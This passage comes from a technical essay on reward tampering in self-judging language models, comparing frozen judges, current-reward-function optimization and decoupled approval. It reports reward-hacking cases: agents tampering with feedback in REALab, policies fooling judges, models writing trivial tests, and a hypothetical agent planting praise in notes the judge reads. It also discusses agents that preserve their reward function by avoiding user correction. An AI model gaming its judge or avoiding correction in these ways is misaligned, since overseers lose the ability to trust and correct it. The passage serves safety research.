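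If B is the better answer, freezing the judge doesn't help, because the judge rates A above B from the start and training makes A increasingly likely. So a fixed error in the judge can misalign both incentives without any spillover.

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, answer quality fell over the two rounds after the corrupted batch. If we take GPT-5's verdicts as true approval, the live judge's updates were misaligned on average. Three rounds are too few to show where training would have converged. Still, by this definition, an algorithm can push a policy towards worse behaviour even though no answer gets more reward for changing the judge.

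### Selecting checkpoints by their own scores

A detached reward removes the incentive from the training step, but model selection can bring it back. Developers train several versions of a model, save checkpoints, and keep the best. If they choose the one with the highest average self-score, they favour models whose judges have become more generous.

In the two-answer example, one detached step gives the same policy for all three values of $c$, but the expected self-scores are 0.567 for $c=1$, 0.554 for $c=0$ and 0.541 for $c=-1$. A developer who compares these runs by self-score will choose the one whose judge became more lenient, although its answers are no better. Scoring all three with the judge from before the step gives each 0.554.

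Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how selection can have this effect. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve measured performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were not there. A change to the training procedure can *reveal* a hidden incentive. In these terms, an incentive to make the judge lenient is present in self-judging. A detached reward hides this incentive from the training step, and selection by self-score can reveal it.

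Their test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but having cooperated at the previous step adds a full point. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers made the learner count only its current reward, so it should have learned to defect, and without outer selection it almost always did.

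They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and the inner learning rule stayed the same, but in large populations the learners now often cooperated, because selection favoured those that had improved their own future circumstances.

This happened even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward already includes the benefit. A checkpoint's self-score likewise reflects past changes in the judge without any long-term planning, because the checkpoint contains the changed judge.

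In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also made users' interests drift further, but only in systems with an accuracy above 60%. In weaker systems, it reduced the drift. A test on a small or poorly trained model may therefore miss the effect.

Choosing once among a few checkpoints creates only weak pressure, since developers can pick only from the changes that spillover happened to produce. The pressure grows when developers repeatedly branch from the winning checkpoint, or use self-scores to choose learning rates and training data. Their selection procedure then favors a lenient judge, even though every gradient step uses a detached reward.

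### Whether all of this is misspecification

One could object that none of this is tampering. The developers asked for answers that score well with whatever judge the latest weights produce, and they got them. If the result is bad, they specified the wrong objective. On this view, even the gridworld agent that changes its reward parameters is only maximizing the reward as its designers implemented it.

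This view has considerable merit because it doesn't require blaming some part of the model. It also fits the case of a reinforced grade, where the developers chose to use whatever grade the model gave as its reward. Krueger and colleagues also describe unwanted influence as a specification problem, a gap between the performance metric and what the designers meant. They add that a metric specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps specify the means. The decision to use a live judge is part of that choice of algorithm.

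"Misspecification" covers two faults that require different repairs. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from the problem of specifying a good reward function because solving one can leave the other unsolved. A misspecified function needs to be replaced with a better one. When Zhu and colleagues added a moderate number of label errors, quality barely fell if they kept using the original judge, so that judge was good enough. The fault was letting the training on answers change it. Zhou's policies learned to convince the judge without solving more problems. In that case the original judge was at fault, and preserving it would have left its errors in place.

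Both faults can occur in the same run. When Zhu and colleagues corrupted most of the first labels, training on those labels did serious damage at once, and the changing judge then caused more. Calling all of this damage misspecification is defensible, but it obscures that freezing the judge could prevent only the later damage.

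## What current-reward-function optimization can and cannot prevent

Training against a saved copy of the judge applies a principle older than language models. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward. Such an agent could rewrite that part to make reward easy to obtain. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function, even futures in which that function has changed. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and worked out what it guarantees and under which assumptions.

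### Valuing the future by today's reward function

At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximizes the rewards it will actually receive up to the last step $m$. A current-reward-function agent scores the same future states with the parameters in force at step $k$:

$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad \text{current reward function: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a reward of +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Suppose it switches the diamond parameter to +1 and then pushes two rocks and a diamond into the goal area. An ordinary agent counts this as 3 points per step. A current-reward-function optimizer uses the initial parameters and counts it as 1 point, less than it would get for the two rocks alone, so it gains nothing by switching the parameter. It also cannot change $\Theta_k$, because $\Theta_k$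 is already set when it chooses its action.

Because the objective can change at every step, the agent may undo its own work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and, after the user corrects its reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by whether they plan for this time inconsistency (TI).

A *TI-considering* agent expects its later self to follow whatever reward function is in force at the time. It may therefore have an incentive to preserve its current reward function, so that its later actions optimize it. In the causal diagram, this incentive follows the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$, with $R_3$ scored by the first step's parameters. According to Claim 2 of the paper, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. In the gridworld, the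 agent avoids the parameter squares, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions. Claim 3 is that it has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function. In the gridworld, it sets out to collect rocks and doesn't walk around the user, who corrects it, so it ends up collecting diamonds.

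The claims assume that the reward function is *private* (it affects the world only through the agent's actions), *uninformative* about how the world responds to those actions, and *state-based* (it scores states of the world, not later versions of itself). Claim 2 requires all three assumptions, while Claim 3 requires only the first and third. Each assumption excludes a real way to fail. For example, if others can see the reward function, an agent may change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

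Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one kind of agent for every purpose. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, but also from changes its user tries to make. A TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct it but does nothing to prevent accidental changes such as spillover.

### A detached self-reward already follows the principle

For a self-judging model with weights $\theta_k$, the principle says to improve the answers by the standards of the judge at $\theta_k$. The corresponding objective is

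$$J_k(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r_{\theta_k}(y),$$

where the policy's weights can vary but the judge's cannot. At $\theta=\theta_k$, its gradient is exactly the policy term derived earlier, without the direct term. Every step with a detached reward therefore follows the current judge. The next step then replaces $J_k$ with $J_{k+1}$ and takes no account of the switch, as a TI-ignoring agent would.

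The shared model that Bhatt and Zitnik trained on medical guidelines is a clear case of current-reward-function optimization, because its rewards come from the weights before each update. They note that the controller's errors enter the reward, and suggest that a separate controller with more knowledge of the guidelines could be more reliable. They are concerned with how good the current evaluator is, whereas current-reward-function optimization assumes that it is good enough.

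The principle matters even less for the policy, because the two sums above are equal when the current judge scores a single answer immediately. It would make a difference if developers credited an answer with scores from later rounds, or if the judge changed during a long task. It is also a reason not to keep the direct gradient term, and not to choose between checkpoints by the score each one gives itself.

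None of this prevents spillover, because Claim 3 rules out only a motive to influence the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave side effects for future work. A TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld wouldn't go out of its way to reach a parameter square, but it would walk across one that lay on its shortest path. Similarly, when policy and judge share weights, almost any update to the policy also changes the judge.

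### Where the assumptions strain

The three assumptions describe a reward function separate from the rest of the agent, so they fit less well when the reward parameters are also the policy's parameters.

Privacy may hold formally, since the weights of a model in training affect the world mainly through its answers, but it fails if people or other systems also act on the model's verdicts. Even where privacy holds, the argument for Claim 2 has a problem. In the diagram, $\Theta_2$ influences the next action only because the later agent tries to satisfy it, but shared weights also determine what the later agent knows and how well it writes. An agent that plans ahead could therefore want to change $\Theta_2$ to make its later self more capable, rather than preserve it.

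Claim 3 has the same problem if the agent plans over several rounds of training. Even if it ignores the coming change in its objective, it can still notice that some answers would lead to more useful training than others. That gives it a reason to influence the weights, and changing the weights also changes the judge. Ordinary training on single answers avoids this only because it gives an answer no credit for what the model learns from it.

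A language model's judge also violates the condition that reward parameters be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues add this condition for agents that are unsure how their environment works. It requires that the reward parameters and the facts about the environment neither influence each other nor have a common cause. But a language model learns to judge from text about the world. For example, a judge that knows the capital of Australia knows it because the facts shaped its training data. Claim 3 still holds, because a TI-ignoring agent assumes that its later selves will not look at the later reward functions.

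The state-based assumption is the easiest to satisfy. If a judge reads only a question and an answer, its score doesn't depend on which judge will be used later. The assumption is harder to satisfy in meta-rewarding, where the model also grades its own verdicts, because the current reward function's scores then also depend on how later versions of the judge behave.

### What it would cost to protect the judge

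A training process that planned ahead like a TI-considering agent could reduce harmful spillover, but it would learn more slowly. The example with two answers shows the trade-off. In it, only the policy uses the weight $u$, both roles use $s$, and the initial judge gives A 0.599 and B 0.5. With $c=-1$, each step towards A also lowers A's score, and ordinary training with a detached reward stops when A's probability reaches 0.690. By the initial judge's scores, the resulting policy averages 0.568, whereas always writing A would score 0.599.

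A process that optimized long-run reward as scored by the initial judge would leave $s$ alone and change only $u$. Its first step would raise A's probability from 0.500 to 0.525, about half the gain of the ordinary step, which reaches 0.549. But because the judge would keep preferring A, A's probability would eventually approach 1.

With $c=1$, the same process would have no reason to hold back, because training leads to A with or without the spillover that raises A's score. This fits Everitt and colleagues' qualification to Claim 2, in which "preserve" means that any behavior optimal under the next reward function must also be optimal under the present one. So even an agent that protects its judge may tolerate considerable drift in the judge, as long as the best answers remain the best.

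A model that answers and grades under two prompts has no obvious counterpart to $u$, a weight that improves the answers without changing the judge. To protect its judge completely, it might have to give up part of nearly every update. A policy that understood its training could protect the judge through its answers. If it always gave the same answer to a given question, and the judge scored identical answers equally, all the advantages would be zero and the weights would not change. The policy would then stop learning, and it would also preserve any mistakes the judge already made, like the gridworld agent that avoids its user.

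### Saving a copy, and when to replace it

Developers can avoid this conflict by storing the judge's weights separately, so that policy updates don't change them. The policy can then change freely, and nobody has to rely on its motives. Freezing the judge for the whole run is stricter than current-reward-function optimization requires, because a frozen judge uses $\Theta_0$ at every step, while a current-reward-function agent would use $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ at later steps.

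Frozen judges are common enough that a method can be called "self-rewarding" even when its judge is frozen. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a comparison method adapted from Yuan and colleagues' loop. A frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter starting model decides whether each proposed answer is correct. The copy receives the question, the evidence and one answer, but not the other options.

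The control experiment by Zhu and colleagues showed how much harm a frozen copy can prevent. The cost is that the copy doesn't benefit from anything the policy learns. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise, a slowly updated copy that they call a teacher. The teacher doesn't grade answers directly. It answers each question eight times, and the policy earns a reward when its own answer matches the teacher's most frequent one. After each policy update, the teacher's weights become

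$$\tilde\theta_k=\alpha\,\tilde\theta_{k-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_k,$$

a running average of the policy's past weights. Over the run, $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. If the policy stood still, a teacher with $\alpha=0.99$ would close half the distance to it in about 69 updates, and one with $\alpha=0.9999$ would need about 6,900. The teacher therefore follows the policy early in training and is nearly frozen by the end.

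Zhang and colleagues compared a slowly updated teacher with a frozen one, using two models, two sets of training questions and eight tests. The updated teacher did better in 29 of the 32 comparisons and tied in one. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the MATH questions, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 92.42% with the updated teacher and 89.46% with the frozen one. The share of correct labels rose steadily with the updated teacher and stayed nearly flat with the frozen one.

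When the current policy supplied the labels by majority vote, the labels' accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed almost to zero. In one example, the model correctly worked out that $m+n=109+33=142$ and then gave 0 as its final answer, because its other attempts also gave 0. The speed of the changes alone doesn't explain the collapse. Without a teacher, every answer also counts as a vote on the label used to grade it, which is no longer true when a separate copy does the voting.

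Another method keeps some of the training answers fixed but lets the judge change. In ordinary self-rewarding, the winning and losing answers become more alike over the rounds, which weakens the training signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, scored both with an outside model and found that the gap shrank by a factor of nine. They therefore took many of the losing answers from the initial model, but the latest model in each round still scored every answer.

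The second half of their method comes close to Schmidhuber's idea. The researchers train a temporary "future" model and have it write new answers, which the present model judges before the real update. With both halves, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 29.44% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from the old losing answers. Using them without the future model, the Llama model won 29.06%, though over four rounds instead of two. Wang and colleagues also found that a 13-billion-parameter outside judge improved both methods, so the model's own judgment was still a limitation.

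Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* for using the newest judge, because a better model should give better labels. They compared a model's written verdicts with the preferences implied by its DPO training. On pairs the model had already trained on, the two disagreed 48% to 50% of the time. Because the implied preferences should closely match the previous judge's labels, they attribute most of this to disagreement between the current judge and the previous one. But two judges choosing at random would also disagree half the time, so the figure may reflect noisy verdicts more than drift between judges. Having the old judge grade the same pairs twice would help distinguish noise from drift.

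A reward function can change even when the judge is frozen. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate 1.7-billion-parameter judge that never changes. The judge scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written by the policy's own 8-billion-parameter network. Training on answers can therefore change the reward by changing the rubrics. To apply current-reward-function optimization here, a developer would have to save the rubric writer as well as the judge.

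Chen and colleagues also compared ways of deciding when to update an evaluator. An earlier method alternated between training the policy and training the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. Under that method, the share of questions on which all answers received the same reward rose from 27% at step 600 to 44% at step 1,000, and the policy learns nothing from such questions. Chen and colleagues instead switched to rubric training when too many groups of answers had uniformly high scores. This gave an average of 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for a fixed schedule and 71.4 for a random one. A new evaluator seems most useful when the old one can no longer tell the answers apart, which a developer can detect without outside labels.

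### A small world with a moving judge

The judge's speed is hard to study in language models because nobody can list all possible answers or know their true quality. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) builds a world where both are possible. An answer is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 possible answers. Each has a fixed true quality hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are two small recurrent networks. The judge starts out partly accurate and then trains on the policy's outputs.

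Sarr reports the average true quality of the policy's answers and the judge's alignment, which is the rank correlation between its scores and the true quality of all 4,096 answers:

| Treatment of the judge | Quality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodically reset towards its initial state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
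| Updated once every ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continually corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

With the fast-moving judge, quality rose in the first iteration and then hardly changed, while the judge's estimate of quality kept rising. The policy had settled on very few answers by the third iteration, which left little room for later improvement. Freezing the judge kept its scores accurate, but the policy barely improved. The slower judge ended up less accurate than the frozen one, yet the policy trained with it produced clearly better answers. Answer quality evidently depends on more than the judge's accuracy over all 4,096 answers, perhaps because the policy never considers many of them.

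The size of the gain is uncertain. Sarr tried updating the judge every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates and reported the best of the three. One of the five baseline runs also got stuck at much lower quality than the others. Averaging several judges removed that bad run and raised the mean by 0.153 without raising the level that successful runs reached. Avoiding the bad run could therefore explain about half of the 0.318 gain from updating the judge less often.

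A more basic limitation for shared weights is that Sarr's judge is a separate network, so the study tests the effect of a moving judge, not of sharing. In the study, updating the judge a tenth as often also means training it a tenth as much. With shared weights, refreshing a saved copy every ten steps delays the spillover but does not reduce it. The result supports giving the policy a stable target for a while, but it doesn't show that a refreshed copy of the policy will be a good judge.

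### The errors that a frozen judge keeps

A frozen judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, so the policy has the whole run to learn to exploit them. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Training favors high scores, so it favors both high quality and large positive errors. Once the policy has made most of the quality improvements it can, exploiting errors may be the easier way to raise the score. Current-reward-function optimization doesn't prevent this, because exploiting the errors increases reward under the current reward function.

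A fixed judge can also become weaker than the policy it grades. In the debate study by Kenton and colleagues, the policy began training slightly worse at solving the mathematics problems than its frozen judge, but it soon overtook the judge and stayed ahead.

Replacing the judge with another company's model may not remove the errors either, since the policies Zhou trained also fooled judges that had no part in their training. A Qwen model checked three of the runs in which Gemma was both policy and judge. The share of wrong answers Qwen accepted rose from 0.345 to 0.617 and 0.638 in two of them, and fell to 0.310 in the third, where Gemma's own pass rate had also fallen.

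A policy can train against a frozen judge without learning to exploit it, at least in runs of ordinary length. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that its developers calibrated once, on answers from four other models, and then froze. They used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and checked all 25,600 sampled answers in each run against the answer key. The reward's calibration error on these answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. An average can hide some overrated answers, but large-scale exploitation would have pushed it above the true accuracy. How long a frozen judge remains useful therefore depends on how good it was when frozen, as well as on how hard the policy optimizes against it.

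### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Everitt and colleagues also discuss an alternative, *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the reward function can improve during training but the agent cannot influence what that function is expected to become. They describe two forms of it.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which it doesn't know, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. Tampering with the feedback would only make that evidence worse. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, though the agent could also do it by interrogating its user. The designers must specify in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants, and the agent can't discover from its own data that they got this wrong. If the model's own verdicts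 are the only feedback, it has no independent evidence about what the user wants.

In the other form, the agent maximizes a *counterfactual reward function*, the one that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting all along. For a self-judging model, this suggests keeping a second copy as the judge and training it only on what would have happened without the policy's updates. If there are no outside labels and the safe policy produces no updates, the second copy is a frozen judge. If people label a fixed set of answers, the copy can learn from those labels without being affected by the policy's training.

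Such a judge could improve without spillover, but it would miss some of the most useful corrections. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if the update would not have occurred under the safe policy. Suppose the policy's answers start to include comments that imitate the judge, as they did in the debate study, and people respond by labeling those answers as wrong. The safe policy would never have written such answers, so nobody would have labeled them, and the counterfactual judge would keep accepting them.

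## What decoupled approval can and cannot separate

Decoupled approval changes which action gets credit for a score, whereas current-reward-function optimization changes the standard by which an agent plans. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval for agents that can corrupt any feedback they receive, including feedback from people. It protects against corruption caused by the agent's actions in the world. When a model judges itself on single answers, the corruption comes from the training step, and the method gives almost no protection.

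### Taking one action and asking about another

The feedback in this method is *approval*, a supervisor's opinion of an action and its long-term consequences. The agent therefore maximizes approval one step at a time, without adding up later scores. An ordinary algorithm takes an action and learns from approval of that same action. If the action tampers with the feedback, the agent receives only the tampered score, so tampering looks like a good choice.

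The agent could instead describe each action to the supervisor and wait for a score before carrying it out. No action could then affect its own score, but someone would have to respond at every step. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. One step of its policy-gradient version works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It draws two independent samples from its policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)$: an action $a$ to take and a query $k$, which is also a possible action.
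3. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
4. It asks for approval of $k$. The supervisor's true opinion is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives a value $\tilde d$ that conditions in $s'$ may have corrupted.
5. It updates its weights by $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

If $k$ always equaled $a$, this would be the ordinary policy gradient. When the two are sampled independently, this step does not reinforce $a$. The agent learns about $a$ only when it draws it as a query, and then a separately drawn action determines whether the feedback is corrupt.

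### Why an equal corruption drops out

Suppose that the corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query, so that $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. The offset $c_{s'}$ depends on the state that the action produced but not on the query. An example is a button that adds ten points to whatever score comes next. Uesato and colleagues prove that such a corruption has no effect on the expected update:

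$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big].$$

The last term splits into two factors because $s'$ depends on $a$, and $a$ is independent of $k$. Its second factor is zero, since probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big]=\sum_k \nabla\pi_\theta(k|s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

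Only the update for uncorrupted approval remains. If $k$ equaled $a$, the corruption and the gradient would depend on the same sample, so the term would not split and training would favor actions that raise the offset.

In one example from the decoupled approval paper, a useful action has a true approval of 1, and a tampering action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the score. An ordinary algorithm receives 1 for the useful action and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, half of its queries about either action come with the extra 10 points. The average scores are then 6 for the useful action and 5 for tampering, so the useful action leads by 1, as it would without corruption.

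The condition on the corruption is strict. If tampering overwrote every score with the same constant, no algorithm could learn anything from the scores. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that no agent can do well in general under unrestricted corruption, and they proposed richer data about the reward channel as the solution (recounted in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, 2026). Feedback on actions the agent did not take is one kind of richer data.

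The condition also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the score only of queries about themselves. Decoupling still helps if such an action is rare. If the policy picks it 1% of the time and it adds 10 points to its own score, a query about it gains only 0.1 points on average, compared with 10 under an ordinary algorithm. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, a weaker guarantee for such cases.

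### Results on the door task

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, the simulated 3D world with movable blocks described earlier, so that all feedback has to pass through physical objects that the agent can push or carry. Moving one of the two blocks corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode, and the agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues report these results:

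| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering comes from learning from approval one step at a time. An agent trained this way has no reason to go to the blocks, because it gets no credit for scores it would collect later. It still tampers when its route to the apples takes it past a block. Decoupling lowers the tampering rate from 18% to 6%, the same rate as the agent trained on the true rewards.

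The experiment used two training runs per method. Tampering rates for the approval methods differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns differed by up to 1 point, so the rise from 13.4 to 13.7 may be due to chance.

The approval came from a network that had learned the task without corruption and did not factor in tampering, so disapproval of tampering does not explain why the decoupled agent avoided the blocks. Penalizing tampering directly worked much worse. When the researchers trained a detector and subtracted a penalty whenever it flagged tampering, the agent learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

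The blocks do not strictly satisfy the theorem's condition, so this result goes somewhat beyond the proof. The researchers also tested 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems in which the corruption depended only on the state. The decoupled agent achieved more than 80% of its approver's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

### Why a second sample does not protect a self-judge

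In single-turn training, the state is a question and the actions are possible answers. A developer would apply decoupled approval by sampling two answers independently, sending one to the user, and having the model judge the other. The update would use only the judged answer and its score.

Sending an answer to the user does not change the judge. The model scores the second answer with the same weights it used to write it, so the first answer does not corrupt the score, and the expected update is the same as in an ordinary policy gradient. The judge changes afterwards, when the optimizer applies an update computed from the query itself. In the earlier two-answer example with $c=1$, decoupled approval would produce the same expected step, and A's score would still rise from 0.599 to 0.622.

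Decoupling blocks the path from an action through the world to the feedback. In the formal model of Uesato and colleagues, only taking an action changes the state, not asking about one. With shared weights, learning from the query changes the judge, and sampling the queried action independently of the action taken does not prevent this.

One could still try to bring the judge's drift under the theorem. Kumar and colleagues argue that tampering with a feedback function is no different from corrupting its output at each step, provided that the agent observes the same feedback. We can therefore write the current judge's score as $r_0(y)+d_\theta(y)$, where $r_0$ is the starting judge and $d_\theta(y)$ is the drift for answer $y$. The expected update becomes

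$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[d_\theta(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

If the drift is the same for every answer to the question, the second term is zero, by the argument in the proof. Decoupling is unnecessary in this case, because the drift is already fixed when the model samples its answers, so the term is also zero under the ordinary policy gradient. If the drift differs between answers, drawing a second sample generally does not remove the term.

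Uesato and colleagues found a related problem in a decoupled version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. For any fixed policy, the action and the query are independent. But the policy changes during training, and when it favors tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Queries about tampering then coincide with inflated scores more often than they would by chance. The algorithm favored the useful action more than 80% of the time in only 15 of 100 runs on the example with two actions. When the researchers gave more weight to updates on rarely chosen queries, this rose to 98 runs.

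In a self-judging model, the shared weights affect both the answers and their scores. Reweighting would not remove this connection, because it only corrects for how often the model samples each answer. A drifted judge would still give an answer the same wrong score, however often that answer is sampled.

### Drift that cancels and drift that does not

Suppose a judge gives three answers scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows how different kinds of drift change the advantages, taken here as each score minus the average:

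| Change in the judge | New scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| All scores rise by 0.1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| Only the first rises by 0.1 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.167, −0.033, −0.133 |
| Only the third rises by 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0, −0.1, 0.1 |

Uniform drift changes neither the ranking nor the update. When only the first score rises, the order stays the same, but the update now pushes the middle answer down instead of leaving it alone. Dividing by the standard deviation, as many systems do, doesn't undo this. The advantages become about 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, instead of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. In the last row, the answer that the judge originally scored lowest now scores highest.

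If training compares each answer only with others to the same question, drift in the judge's scores leaves advantages unchanged as long as it is uniform within each question. The drift can differ between questions, so the judge could start to score chemistry answers higher and history answers lower.

A change that looks uniform inside the network may not be uniform in the scores. Many judges produce a number $z$ and convert it to a probability $\sigma(z)$. If $z$ rises by 1 for every answer, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.96 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.73. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.23.

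Uniform drift can also do harm when a system uses absolute scores. If a developer keeps every answer scoring above 0.8 as a training example, raising all scores by 0.1 lets in answers that the original judge would have excluded. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar contrast in REALab, where random movements often shifted the feedback by a constant for a whole episode. This only added noise for approval methods, but for agents that learned by imitation, the shifted values corresponded to different actions, so the agents copied the wrong ones. Their returns fell to about a half or a quarter of their level with reliable feedback.

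Spillover is unlikely to be uniform, because the spillover formula gives a separate prediction for each answer. In the earlier example, training on "Sydney" would probably raise its score more than that of "Canberra". Training then acts like a self-aggrandizing action, except that its effect persists. In the decoupled algorithm, a self-aggrandizing action gains only when the agent happens to take it and ask about it on the same step, whereas a change in the weights inflates the score of "Sydney" every time the model writes it.

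Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this kind of drift in a model that both generates images and judges whether they match the prompt. The reward was detached, so the judge could change only through spillover. Before training, they collected 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image in the model's internal representation. They then tracked how often the judge scored the good image higher. Uniform drift cannot affect this measure because it raises both scores equally.

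Before training, the judge ranked the good image above the bad one 81.2% of the time. After training with shared weights, the median over five runs was 63.0%, and the rate fell in every run. A frozen judge stayed at 81.2%. The shared judge did worst, at 58.5%, when the bad image partly matched the prompt. Spillover therefore damaged the judge's ability to compare answers, which group-based training depends on.

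Developers who want to monitor drift should choose a measure that separates the two kinds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes 1 minus the correlation between a judge's current and initial scores. Adding a constant to all scores leaves the correlation unchanged, so the measure ignores uniform drift. But if a developer calculates it across many questions, a judge that starts giving higher scores only to chemistry answers would register as drifting, although this might not change any advantage. Calculating it separately for each question would avoid this. The measure also doesn't distinguish a judge that has improved from one that has become worse, and the survey leaves testing it to future work.

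### Agents that change what the judge reads

Decoupled approval is more useful for agents that act over many steps in an environment that the judge also sees. Suppose a judge reads a coding agent's working folder before scoring each command. The agent might add a line to its notes claiming that all the work so far is excellent. If that line raises the judge's scores, ordinary training rewards the command that wrote it.

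With decoupling, the agent runs one command and the judge scores another, drawn independently. If the agent writes a line in the notes that makes the judge more generous, the higher score goes to the second command, so writing the line earns no credit on average. This works as long as the line raises all scores equally. A line that specifically praises editing the notes would raise the scores of such edits more than others, and the protection would weaken as the agent came to favor them.

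Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, MONA, on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The tests helped determine the reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so almost any program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of its future usefulness. This removed the incentive to write easy tests for the sake of the next step, and the model wrote better programs even though its measured reward was lower.

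MONA does not use independent queries, and it leaves an incentive to influence the approval of the current step. Learning one step at a time may be enough if each action is small, but Uesato and colleagues point out that a single high-level action can start a long sequence of smaller ones, including some that tamper. For example, a command could run a script that edits the judge's instructions before the judge gives its score. Decoupling the query from the action would help here. If the developer can save the folder before each command and have the judge read the saved version, the command cannot affect its own score, and a second sample is unnecessary.

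The drawback of decoupling is that the judge has to assess commands that nobody runs. It must predict what would have happened, whereas an ordinary judge can look at the result. In *S3Gym* (2026), agents scored their own steps in simulated environments, and their scores were less reliable when the reward depended on hidden dynamics, an opponent's strategy or the exact state of several objects. The agents had taken those steps, so judging hypothetical ones is likely to be harder.

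Decoupling protects such an agent only from changes in what the judge reads. If the agent and the judge also share weights, each update still changes how the judge interprets the folder. Kumar and colleagues note that accidental tampering is hard to avoid when the feedback mechanism consists of things the agent must use for its task. Shared weights are an extreme case, because the agent cannot learn the task without changing them.

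### Three meanings of "decoupled"

Researchers use "decoupled" for three separations that solve different problems:

| Separation | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's grade from its reward | Reward for giving itself high grades | The need for another source of reward |
| The query from the action | Credit for actions that raise all scores through the environment | Changes that training makes to the judge |
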